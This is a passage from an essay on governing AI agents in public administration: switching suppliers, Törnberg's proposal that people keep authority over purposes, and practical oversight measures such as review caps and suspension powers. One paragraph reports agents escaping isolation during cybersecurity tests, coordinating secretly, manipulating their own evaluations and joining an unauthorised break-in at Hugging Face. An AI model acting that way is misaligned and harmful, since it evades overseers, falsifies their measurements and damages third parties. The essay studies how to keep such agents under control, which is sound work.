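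A city also needs to be able to change suppliers. In Michigan, dependence on a vendor made the benefits agency's software harder to change. The EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch since September 2025 and will ban switching charges from January 2027. But it lets suppliers keep their trade secrets, so a city might get back its permit files without the model that scored them.

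With ordinary software, the city can write the contract so that the supplier must provide a copy of the source code. With AI, it would also need the model, the instructions given to it and a record of past decisions. Few leading AI companies will hand over their models, so the city should at least own its written policies and a set of test cases with agreed answers, which another supplier could use to build a replacement. To check whether it could switch, the city could have a second supplier process the previous month's applications once a year.

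### Authority over purposes

Many of these rules assume that people can follow individual decisions, which is hard when thousands of AI agents work together. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes that people keep authority over an institution's purposes, priorities and acceptable risks, while agents decide how to pursue those aims without approval of each step. The people with that authority would have to answer to those affected. In scientific research, for instance, people would set goals and reward independently confirmed progress, and agents would choose the hypotheses and methods.

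Agents can organise around a purpose other than the one people set for them. Törnberg begins with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation on OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and tried to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked.

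Törnberg therefore wants records of what agents do and which models they run on, independent appeals, and rules that people can revise. Since anyone can copy or replace an agent, responsibility would rest with an identifiable person or organisation that operates it. These measures would help people discover when agents had stopped acting as intended, but Törnberg leaves mostly open the conditions under which people could then correct them.

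One difficulty is that purposes and methods overlap. A council might tell its agents to make the streets livelier while letting residents sleep. That doesn't settle how many complaints are acceptable in exchange for another café, so the agents would decide, one permit at a time. To keep authority over the purpose, the council would have to recognize this trade-off and set limits on it, such as a maximum number of late permits per street. It would also need sources of information other than the agents, such as a sample of applications decided by officials and a complaints line that people answer.

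The council would have to act in time, too. If agents decide 200 applications a day and the council meets every 20 working days, the agents can make 4,000 decisions before the council can react to a problem. A cap on how many applications the agents can decide between reviews would limit the damage. The council must also control something the agents can't work without, such as access to the permit database, and be able to manage for a while after cutting them off.

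Finally, somebody with the authority has to want to use it. A mayor who likes what the agents are doing has no reason to stop them, even if residents object. Letting a third of the councillors force a review, or a suspension until the full council votes, would give the power to people who might use it. The safeguards proposed for military AI have the same weakness if the leader they are meant to restrain can switch them off.

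No one has yet tested whether this division of authority works. Törnberg suggests giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, then comparing what they achieve and whether they stay within their limits. A first example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that Törnberg designed and runs, which has a public log and a rulebook that software can read. It puts five of Törnberg's seven principles into practice, but Törnberg's list of the five doesn't include human direction or the revision of rules in response to experience. A more direct test would be to change the agents' purpose halfway through a task and measure how long they kept pursuing the old one. Törnberg acknowledges that such experiments can measure whether agents follow a goal, but not whether the people who set it had the right to.
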